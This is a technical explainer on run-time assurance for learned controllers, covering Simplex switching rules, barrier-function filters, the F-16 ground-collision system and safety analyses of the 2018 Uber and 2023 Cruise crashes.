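Assume that a car at 20 metres per second approaches a stationary obstacle. The switching logic checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and once it decides to switch, another 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act. The network might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared throughout. If the switching logic leaves the network in control at one check, the network can therefore affect the car for another 0.3 seconds. In that time:

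- the car's speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.3 = 20.9 metres per second;
- the car covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 6.1 metres.

The backup then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs 20.9² / (2 × 6) = 36.4 metres to stop. The car must switch when the gap falls below about 42.5 metres.

Braking alone from 20 metres per second takes 33.3 metres. A rule based on this figure would leave the network in control 34 metres from the obstacle, and in the worst case the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 metres per second.

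| Case | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance | Switch below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 6.1 m | 36.4 m | 42.5 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 6.1 m | 72.8 m | 78.9 m |
| Dry road, a check every 0.5 s | 14.7 m | 40.7 m | 55.4 m |
| Dry road, network unable to accelerate | 6.0 m | 33.3 m | 39.3 m |

The wet road affects the threshold far more than the delays do. If the car can't detect whether the road is wet, it has to use the 79-metre threshold everywhere, and on a dry road it takes control from the network almost two seconds earlier than necessary. The last row shows that limiting the network's control authority, so that it cannot accelerate near an obstacle, lets it stay in control for longer.

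Sensor errors also increase the threshold. If the measured gap may be 1 metre too long and the measured speed 0.5 metres per second too low, the dry-road threshold rises to about 45.4 metres.

### The proof and its assumptions

The proof that the rule keeps the system safe is an induction over the checks:

1. The system engages the network only in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose the state is recoverable at some check. If every state that the network could reach before the next check is also recoverable, the network stays in control, and the state is still recoverable at the next check.
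3. If the network could reach a state that is not recoverable, the backup takes over. The current state is recoverable, so the backup keeps the system safe from then on.

The state is therefore recoverable at every check, and the system never leaves the constraint set. The definition of "recoverable" has to account for any switching delay. In the braking example, the backup must still be able to stop the car after the network has controlled it for another 0.2 seconds.

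The argument needs four assumptions:

- *Plant model.* The equations correctly describe how the system responds to commands. In the example, the brakes really do slow the car at 6 metres per second squared.
- *Disturbance bound.* Outside influences stay within known limits. The example assumes that the road doesn't slope and the obstacle doesn't move towards the car.
- *State estimate.* The sensors report the gap and the speed within a known error.
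- *Timing.* The checks happen on schedule, and the brakes respond within the assumed delay.

If any of these is false, the handover may come too late even though the switching logic is free of errors.

The proof assumes nothing about the network except the range of commands it can issue. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying safety therefore doesn't get harder as the unverified controller becomes more complex. This makes the design attractive for very large models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots whose software includes vision-language models. But Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance is meant to add confidence and does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

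### Finding the recoverable set

For the braking car, a short formula describes the recoverable set, but for most systems the set is harder to describe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the original Simplex method works well when the system's equations and safety limits are linear. Engineers can then get both a backup and a switching boundary by solving a single optimisation problem, called a linear matrix inequality. Nonlinear systems have no comparable direct method.

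The boundary engineers calculate in advance is often an ellipsoid inside the true recoverable set. Every state inside the ellipsoid is recoverable, but many states outside it may be too, in which case the switching logic takes control from the network more often than necessary. This reduces performance but is safe, whereas an ellipsoid that extended beyond the recoverable set would be dangerous.

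The alternative is to simulate the backup during operation. The switching logic starts from the state in question, calculates what the backup would do over the next few seconds, and checks that the simulated system stays within the constraint set and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely. This state could be a standstill in a suitable place for a car, or a circle in clear airspace for an aircraft. A program can only check the simulated path at separate moments, so engineers need short intervals between checks or a margin that covers what happens in between. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions become less accurate the longer the simulated manoeuvre lasts.

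The US Air Force's F-16s have a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The unverified controller is the human pilot. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling until its wings are level and pulling up at 5 g, and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is good evidence that the mechanism works outside the laboratory, at least where the hazard is terrain that engineers can map in advance.

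### Giving control back to the network

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design never gives up control once it has taken over. That may be acceptable for a car that has stopped, but a drone that can only circle will never finish its task. Returning control to the network as soon as the state is just inside the switching boundary can also cause problems, because the state may cross the boundary again at the next step, and control then switches back and forth.

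Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the network. The switching logic can simulate the network for a number of steps and return control only if the network would not trigger another switch in that time, or it can wait until the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The paper's formula for the second condition uses the largest distance to any state that would trigger a switch. It should presumably use the smallest, because a system about to switch again can still be far from some of those states.

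Neither condition affects safety, as long as the network never gets control in a state where the switching rule would immediately take it away. Once the network is back in control, the switching rule applies again at every check.

To reduce handovers, Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control. At each step, the network proposes a command that the system doesn't carry out. A simulation calculates the state that command would have led to, and the training algorithm gives the network a large penalty if the backup could not have recovered from it.

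An experiment with an inverted pendulum shows why the penalty matters. Phan and colleagues trained networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, for a million time steps each. In one version, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, they replaced it with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, they penalised the network for its own command and used the backup's commands only to end the run safely. They then tested each network from the same 1,000 random starting states. With both algorithms, the networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, and the penalised networks never did.

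This is probably because the backup always corrected the first kind of network's mistakes before their consequences could enter the training data. A network trained with a backup can therefore come to depend on it. However, the pendulum has only a few state variables, and a million training steps can cover its state space densely, so the penalty may work less well in a car.

### Checking a plan in place of proving a backup

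The backup in all these designs has to be proved safe in advance, which may be impossible for a complicated one. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement. In their Black-Box Simplex, the network and the backup may both be wrong, and the switching logic always keeps one plan that it has already checked. Each step works as follows:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The backup extends this command into a plan, with the network's command first and a series of recovery commands after it.
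3. The switching logic simulates the plan and checks that it is permanently safe, which means that the system stays safe throughout and can repeat the last command forever without harm.
4. If the plan passes, the switching logic stores it and carries out its first command, which is the network's.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

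The induction is now about the stored plan. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the switching logic replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so one is always available. The timing assumption is also weaker. A slow check interrupts the network but doesn't endanger the system, as long as the switching logic can abandon the check and continue with the stored plan on time.

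In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Neither controller guarantees this, because both depend on an optimisation program that may stop at a poor solution. With 12 robots, the switching logic rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

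The team also measured how long the check takes when positions and velocities are uncertain. For seven robots, it took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 300 milliseconds between steps, so computing time is no obstacle here. However, errors accumulate because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't respond to what happens. A velocity error of 0.1, as used in one of the tests, adds an error of 0.36 to a robot's position over 12 steps, and two robots approaching each other could both have such an error. The switching logic has to reject any plan that would be unsafe within this range. A backup that measures the state and corrects its course would be less affected.

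The second case study simulates groups of F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle. The backup is the set of neural networks that approximate the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables, and each aircraft runs them against every other aircraft. This goes beyond the two-aircraft encounters the system was built for. The networks also assume that an aircraft starts turning immediately, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. The switching logic requires a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

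| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. The results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system if a reliable check is placed between them and the aircraft. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the check used a model without disturbances and the aircraft behaved exactly as the model predicted. The smallest separation in the 15-aircraft run was six inches above the limit, although the limit was 1,000 feet greater than the near-collision distance, which leaves room for some error.

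Simulation speed is also a concern for the larger groups. The simulation program runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system makes a decision every two seconds. In that time, a single processor core could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft, which is probably too short to show that they have turned away from one another. A real system would need a faster program or many cores in parallel. A single switching logic would also need the state of every aircraft and the ability to command them all.

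### Barrier functions as a switching boundary

For a backup that engineers can analyse in advance, a barrier certificate provides a check that takes less computation. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is positive only in recoverable states and negative in unsafe ones. While the backup is in control, the closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so the backup cannot carry the system across the boundary at *h* = 0. For the braking car, ignoring delays, a suitable function is the gap minus the braking distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/12.

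*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching rule from such a function. At each step, the switching logic predicts the next value of *h* from its current value and its rates of change, given the command that the network proposes. It then subtracts an upper bound on the prediction error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so close to the edge of the operating range that the error bound might not hold. The switching logic evaluates a polynomial and needs no simulation.

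The team applied the method to a small power grid with solar panels, where a neural network controls the voltage every 3.2 milliseconds. The voltage has to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts, which puts the upper limit at 494.4 volts. To find out how early the rule switches to the backup, the team replaced the network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over at an average of 492.1 volts, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. In another 100 runs with the real network, the rule never switched to the backup, and the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup.

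The rule therefore interferes very little, and it leaves about 9 milliseconds of margin. The error bound covers only the approximation of *h*, not errors in the equations that describe the grid. The team compared its equations with an industry-standard simulator and found voltage differences of at most 0.08 per cent in the configuration with solar panels alone, well below the 0.46 per cent between the switching voltage and the limit. But the simulator is also a model, and the team did not test the design on a physical grid.

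### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Simplex designs choose between two commands, whereas a filter calculates the safe command closest to the network's. Hobbs and colleagues call one family of these methods active set invariance filtering. Many filters use the same kind of function *h*, but apply the condition on its rate of change to every command, including the network's. The filter passes the network's command unchanged if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise, an optimisation program searches for the nearest command that does.

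In the braking example, the condition limits the acceleration to 6 × (γ*h*/*v* − 1), where γ is a constant that the engineers choose. With γ = 1 per second and no delays, a network that asks for 3 metres per second squared at a speed of 20 metres per second gets the following:

| Gap to the obstacle | *h* | Acceleration after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 36.7 m | 3 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
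| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

The passengers would probably prefer this to a Simplex design, which lets the network accelerate until the gap is 42.5 metres and then brakes at full strength. A filter also needs no separate backup, because the changed command is itself the recovery. But the competence premise still applies, so engineers have to show that a safe command exists in every state the filter allows and that the program finds it in time.

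*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious weakness. If commands affect the system in complicated enough ways, the optimisation problem becomes so hard that nobody can reliably bound its running time. Constraints can also conflict, so that no command satisfies them all. When an optimisation fails, Black-Box Simplex can use its stored plan, but a plain filter has no fallback.

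The two papers disagree about which design behaves more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters eliminate the chatter of switching designs, while Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a fault of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off. The braking example suggests that both can be right. With γ = 1, a one-metre error in the gap changes the permitted acceleration by 0.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. With γ = 10, the filter would intervene later, but the same error would change the permitted acceleration by 3 metres per second squared.

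A third option is to blend the two commands, giving the backup more weight as the system approaches the boundary. Blending produces smooth commands, but Jäger and colleagues note that it is hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other out. For example, if the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal mixture steers straight at it.

### ASTM F3269 and the Collins Aerospace demonstration

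ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for drones whose software includes functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. It arranges run-time assurance around four kinds of component:

- the complex function, which can be a neural network;
- a monitor that watches for violations of safety boundaries;
- one or more recovery control functions;
- a switch that decides which output reaches the aircraft.

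The standard allows several recovery functions because an aircraft may have to avoid other aircraft, the ground and forbidden airspace. Two of these dangers can occur at once, and a climb to avoid the ground might lead towards another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice between recovery functions as an open research problem. The most promising approach seems to be a single system that handles all the dangers together, as one successor to the F-16's ground-avoidance system does for the ground and other aircraft.

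Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a demonstration by Collins Aerospace that links this structure to a neural network for taxiing. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the aircraft steers accordingly. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimate the same distance without machine learning:

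- The first integrates the velocity from satellite positioning. It is the preferred source.
- The second finds the centre line in camera images by looking for edges and patterns. It takes over if satellite positioning is missing or less accurate, and it can also correct the satellite-based position.
- The third integrates the aircraft's measured acceleration. It is the last resort, because small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

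A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues a normal, slow or halt command. The choice depends on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked now, which applies the idea of a recoverable state. The slow command reduces unnecessary stops on the runway because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors more time to improve their estimates. The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the code matches those specifications.

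To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One network trained only on morning images had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to taxi it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as individual demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the parts work together but not how reliably. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For a painted line on a runway they probably can, since satellite positioning and a map give nearly the same information.

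The second problem Collins worked on was collision avoidance in the air, where an aircraft cannot simply halt. In the planned design, the aircraft receives the positions, headings and speeds of other aircraft by radio. A network proposes an avoidance manoeuvre, and a conventional avoidance function serves as the backup. A monitor and a contingency manager oversee both. The design is meant to keep the required separation under stated assumptions about how other traffic behaves. These assumptions correspond to the disturbance bound in the proof.

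The team later flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance and published the work in 2022. Flying exposes the design to real sensors, radio links and computing delays, which simulations may represent badly, but mathematical analysis is better at finding rare mistakes. Cofer (2023) reports that his team used the verification tool Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor that tracks the distance between the aircraft could catch this error even if nobody had predicted it, provided that the backup takes over while there is still room to turn.

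### Several backups on one robot

Jäger and colleagues address the problem that a single backup with one fixed boundary often takes control too early. Their robot is meant to deliver parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second and must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The backup is a simple geometric program that steers towards a point farther along the path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on the path's curvature, so a single boundary that holds for every bend has to be set very cautiously.

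The team therefore divides the possible curvatures into ranges and calculates a recoverable set for each before the robot moves. During operation, the switching logic estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the sets for the matching ranges. If the path spans several ranges, the state must belong to all of their sets. Similarly, a car could use the 79-metre threshold only when the road is wet.

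The design also has two backups with different settings, such as different speeds. The network may stay in control if at least one backup could recover the robot from the predicted state. If neither could, the backup that passed the previous check takes over. Adding a backup can only enlarge the set of states in which the network may drive, and each backup can remain simple enough to analyse.

One step of the safety argument seems incomplete. Each set is precalculated on the assumption that the curvature stays within one range for the whole recovery. A robot that could recover on either a left-hand or a right-hand bend might not recover on a path that changes from one to the other partway through. Requiring the state to belong to both sets does not by itself guarantee recovery, because the robot might leave the second set while it is still recovering on the first bend.

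The team tested the design in three stages. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proofs, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot safe when the team injected faults. In a second simulator, which included physical effects that the equations leave out, the team had to find by experiment how far ahead the switching logic should look. Tests on the real robot indicated that this value was about right, and the design also kept the robot safe when a network trained by imitation was driving it.

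The switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case, which is less than a tenth of the time available in each cycle. The slowest case took almost 150 times as long as the average, so an even slower one is conceivable, but the margin is comfortable. The prediction distance is a weaker point because, on the real robot, it comes from experiments rather than the proof. The claim that the backup takes over in time is therefore only as reliable as those experiments.

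## Wrong switching decisions

A sound backup is no help if the switching logic never engages it, engages it too late or starts the wrong manoeuvre. Engaging it without need can also do harm. There are five ways to switch wrongly:

| Error | Assumption that typically fails | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | The specification of danger covers every dangerous situation | Triggers that do not depend on recognising the danger |
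| Late switch | The plant model and the timing are right | A longer look-ahead or a larger margin |
| Needless switch | The state estimate is accurate | Better sensing, or confirmation before acting |
| Repeated switching | The problem is over when control returns to the network | A stricter condition for returning control |
| Wrong fallback action | The fallback action suits the situation | Several fallback actions and a sound rule for choosing |

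### A hazard analysis for a learned autopilot

Engineers can look for these errors before building anything. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did so in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. A run-time assurance filter corrects the network's commands to prevent a collision or a departure from the permitted area.

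The analysts first list the accidents and hazards and draw a diagram of which parts of the system command which others. For each command, they then ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, given in the wrong context, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. For every dangerous case, they work out how it could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

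These questions cover all five switching errors. For example, a missing intervention is a failure to switch, and one that ends too soon may lead to repeated switching. The method can find accidents in which every component works as its designers intended, which an analysis of component failures would miss. However, it gives no probabilities, and it depends on the analysts thinking of the right scenarios.

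Have Leash also has a second layer of protection. The test aircraft has its own flight limits, and if it exceeds one, it disconnects both the network and the filter and a safety pilot takes over. The two layers could interfere with each other. A hard turn to avoid the lead aircraft might exceed a limit, which would end the manoeuvre halfway and leave the pilot to finish it.

### Late switches on the parcel robot

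Jäger and colleagues measured late switching on their parcel robot, which must stay within 1 metre of its path. In the simulation that matched their proofs, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the largest deviation over 4,000 runs to 0.98 metres.

The team then drove the real robot around circles of three sizes, with either backup alone or both together. It injected 5 to 10 faults for each combination. The totals were:

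| Look-ahead | Takeovers by a backup | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The assumed plant model was wrong because its equations leave out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. As a result, the robot was often beyond recovery by the time a backup took over. Ten steps had appeared to be enough in a more realistic simulator, but the real robot still broke the limit three times. Even the result for 15 steps is limited evidence, because zero violations in 70 takeovers shows only that the violation rate is below about one in 23, with 95 per cent confidence.

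All three violations with a ten-step look-ahead occurred when both backups were available. With a single backup and the same look-ahead, the robot had no violations in 86 takeovers. The faster backup can recover from fewer states, and the team traced the violations to moments when the logic switched directly to it. Having several fallback actions helps when one of them would be wrong for the situation, but it also means that the switching logic can choose the wrong one.

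A longer look-ahead does not help against dangers outside the specification. This robot's specification defines danger only as distance from the path, so the switching logic would not react to a child standing on the path.

### Repeated switching

If the network is still faulty when it regains control, the robot drifts off again and a backup has to take over once more. On the gentlest circle with a ten-step look-ahead, each choice of backup led to 25 to 28 takeovers, although the team reports injecting at most 10 faults. The counts do not distinguish repeated takeovers for one fault from needless ones.

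The usual remedy for rapid switching is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues tried three return thresholds in simulation and found no systematic effect, probably because even the most lenient one returned control only when the robot was well inside the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, which keeps the backup in control until the system meets specified criteria. This prevents rapid switching, but the system spends longer with reduced performance.

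Each handover can also jolt the machine. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a design for an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. The design's switch must not cause large jolts that could damage the aircraft, and it must not go back and forth between fallbacks. It can phase out the old controller to soften a handover.

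The switching rule has to allow for the time a gradual handover takes. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 metres per second had to switch when the gap fell below 42.5 metres. If its braking built up evenly over one second rather than starting at full strength, the car would need about 10 metres more to stop, so the threshold would rise to about 53 metres.

### The cost of needless interventions

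Making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed interventions but increases needless ones. Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It brakes the car needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the network makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, there are 36 needless stops for every necessary one. If more than one in 36 needless stops leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes more collisions than it prevents, although they may be less severe.

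Engineers can reduce false alarms by switching only if the alarm persists. This works well against random noise but less well against something like a metal sign that misleads the radar for several seconds. Waiting also requires a larger threshold distance. In the braking example, a one-second wait would raise the threshold from 42.5 to about 76 metres if the network accelerated during the wait. If engineers add the wait without raising the threshold, the system will make fewer needless switches but will make necessary ones too late.

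The parcel robot has a similar problem when it estimates how sharply its path bends. If it fits a curve to a long stretch of path, it may underestimate a sudden bend and fail to intervene, but with a short stretch, sensor noise causes needless takeovers. The team chose the long stretch for the real robot, accepting some risk of missed interventions to avoid needless ones.

Needless interventions also give people a reason to weaken the monitor. The Sant'Anna rover has small side zones and the Runway Sign Classifier has a lenient threshold for this reason, but neither choice was based on an estimate of how many dangerous errors the monitor would then miss.

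The requirements for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System address this problem. The first priority is to do no harm, the second is not to interfere with the pilot, and the third is to prevent collisions. Non-interference ranks above collision prevention because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. If the system kept pulling them away from it, they would have good reason to switch it off and would then lose its protection entirely.

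The system therefore waits until its recovery manoeuvre would only just clear the terrain. It entered service in 2014, and by the early 2020s the US Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that a monitor can be useful even if it rarely intervenes. However, the count of saved pilots does not include missed or needless interventions, so it is not enough to judge whether the system strikes the best balance between them.

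The same priorities may not suit a learned component. The F-16 system can wait because a trained pilot is usually in control and rarely needs help. A network whose errors are more frequent or less well understood may need a monitor that intervenes earlier, even if it interferes more.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

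| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It predicted a collision and began a one-second suppression of emergency braking |
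| 0.2 s | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 s | The car hit her at about 63 kilometres per hour |

The perception software in Uber's car, the part that is usually learned in such cars, never classified the woman as a pedestrian. But it had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, and most of what went wrong afterwards was due to the system's design. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions, then treated it as stationary or assumed it would follow its lane. The discarded positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's path, whatever its classification. Uber later changed the system to keep earlier positions.

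The one-second suppression was also deliberate. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so the delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The fear was reasonable, because collisions from behind were a real risk. Over the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking.

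After the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If the collision was unavoidable, it would slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Braking would therefore take 1.4 seconds to reach its limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the system detected the emergency.

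A rough estimate from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began.

| Response | Approximate speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Full braking at 7 m/s² after the one-second delay | 60 km/h |
| Immediate braking that built up at Uber's permitted rate | 50 to 55 km/h |
| Immediate full braking at 7 m/s² | 28 km/h |
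| Immediate full braking at 9 m/s², roughly what police found the road allowed | The car stops just short |

The last two rows are optimistic because real brakes don't respond instantly. Even so, the delay took up nearly all the time in which braking could have helped. Removing it would have made only a modest difference unless the limit on build-up was also relaxed.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could have served as an independent backup. Uber's design deactivated it whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that both systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that deactivating the system without fully replacing it removed a layer of redundancy. After the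 crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. These results are probably too favourable. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the test car was travelling at about 69 kilometres per hour, the maximum speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. The NTSB also reports that the system could reduce speed by at most 45 kilometres per hour for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 16.

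With the factory system off, the operator was the only remaining backup. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road while she repeatedly looked at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's inadequate safeguards against such inattention contributed to the crash. The automated driving system did not alert the operator when the suppression began, so her first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

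### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws safety lessons from them.

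The pedestrian had first walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. While she was crossing, the Cruise car accelerated from about 9 to 22 kilometres per hour because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but Koopman points out that California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The Cruise car then failed to recognise the danger beside it because its specification of danger had a gap. Its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between the two, but the planning software only checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's own path. The Nissan hit the pedestrian in view of the Cruise car's camera. The Cruise car did not slow down, and it hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds later.

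The car requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 30 kilometres per hour. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly. If it had treated the first collision as a warning, it would have had about two more seconds. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

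What happened next was a switch to the wrong fallback action:

1. The car came to a stop 1.8 seconds after impact, with the pedestrian underneath.
2. The collision detection system wrongly inferred that something had hit the side of the car. The software had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of her.
3. For a side collision, the rules called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the position seem unacceptable.
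4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

Her legs stayed in view of the car's cameras throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent concluded that the software's error about her position contributed to the pullover, but that its trouble classifying her before the impact did not, because the post-collision rules treat anything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. Exponent also found no hardware or software failure, so the parts seem to have worked as designed in a situation that the design did not handle.

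Correcting the map would probably have prevented this pullover, but it would not have fixed the underlying problem. If the same collision had happened in an inner lane and the system had again inferred a side impact, the car would still have driven towards the kerb, even with a correct map.

A much simpler check stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car, so one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. This difference triggered a degraded mode, which brought the car to a halt. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check worked despite the perception software's failure because it did not have to recognise a person. But it was slow, and the car had already been moving for about four seconds when the degraded mode began.

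Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited, they would have had a chance to stop it from moving again.

Waiting for approval would also produce needless stops, since most minor collisions leave nobody under the car. A stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that obstructed emergency services. But after a collision with an unidentified object, it is unclear what is under the car, and letting a person look is worth a short delay in traffic.

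### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

The monitors considered so far mostly use distances, positions and speeds. When the learned component is a camera network, the monitor may have no such measurement to compare, so designers sometimes trigger the switch when the network's confidence score is low or when a novelty detector finds an input unlike the training data.

If the switch relies on the network's confidence scores or on a detector, the switch becomes hard to assure too. A situation that makes the network's answers wrong can also make its confidence scores wrong, and calibrating the scores on test data helps only in situations that resemble those data. The detector is usually learned as well, so it needs its own assurance evidence.

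An unfamiliar scene is also not necessarily dangerous. A van with an unusual paint scheme may look unlike anything in the training data and pose no threat. Familiar scenes can still be dangerous, as in the San Francisco collision. The pedestrian was in a crosswalk, and the car's software had tracked her correctly for over half a minute before the Nissan hit her. The danger came from how two familiar road users were moving, which a detector that examines one image at a time could easily miss.

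The detector must keep both false alarms and missed errors rare. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images raises 360 false alarms an hour. Suppose the safety case allows the detector to miss at most one in 10,000 of the network's dangerous errors. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers must test the detector on about 30,000 such errors, and it must catch every one. If the network makes one such error every 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours of driving. Engineers can create errors artificially with fog, damaged images or badly trained networks, but a detector that catches those may still miss the errors that occur on the road.

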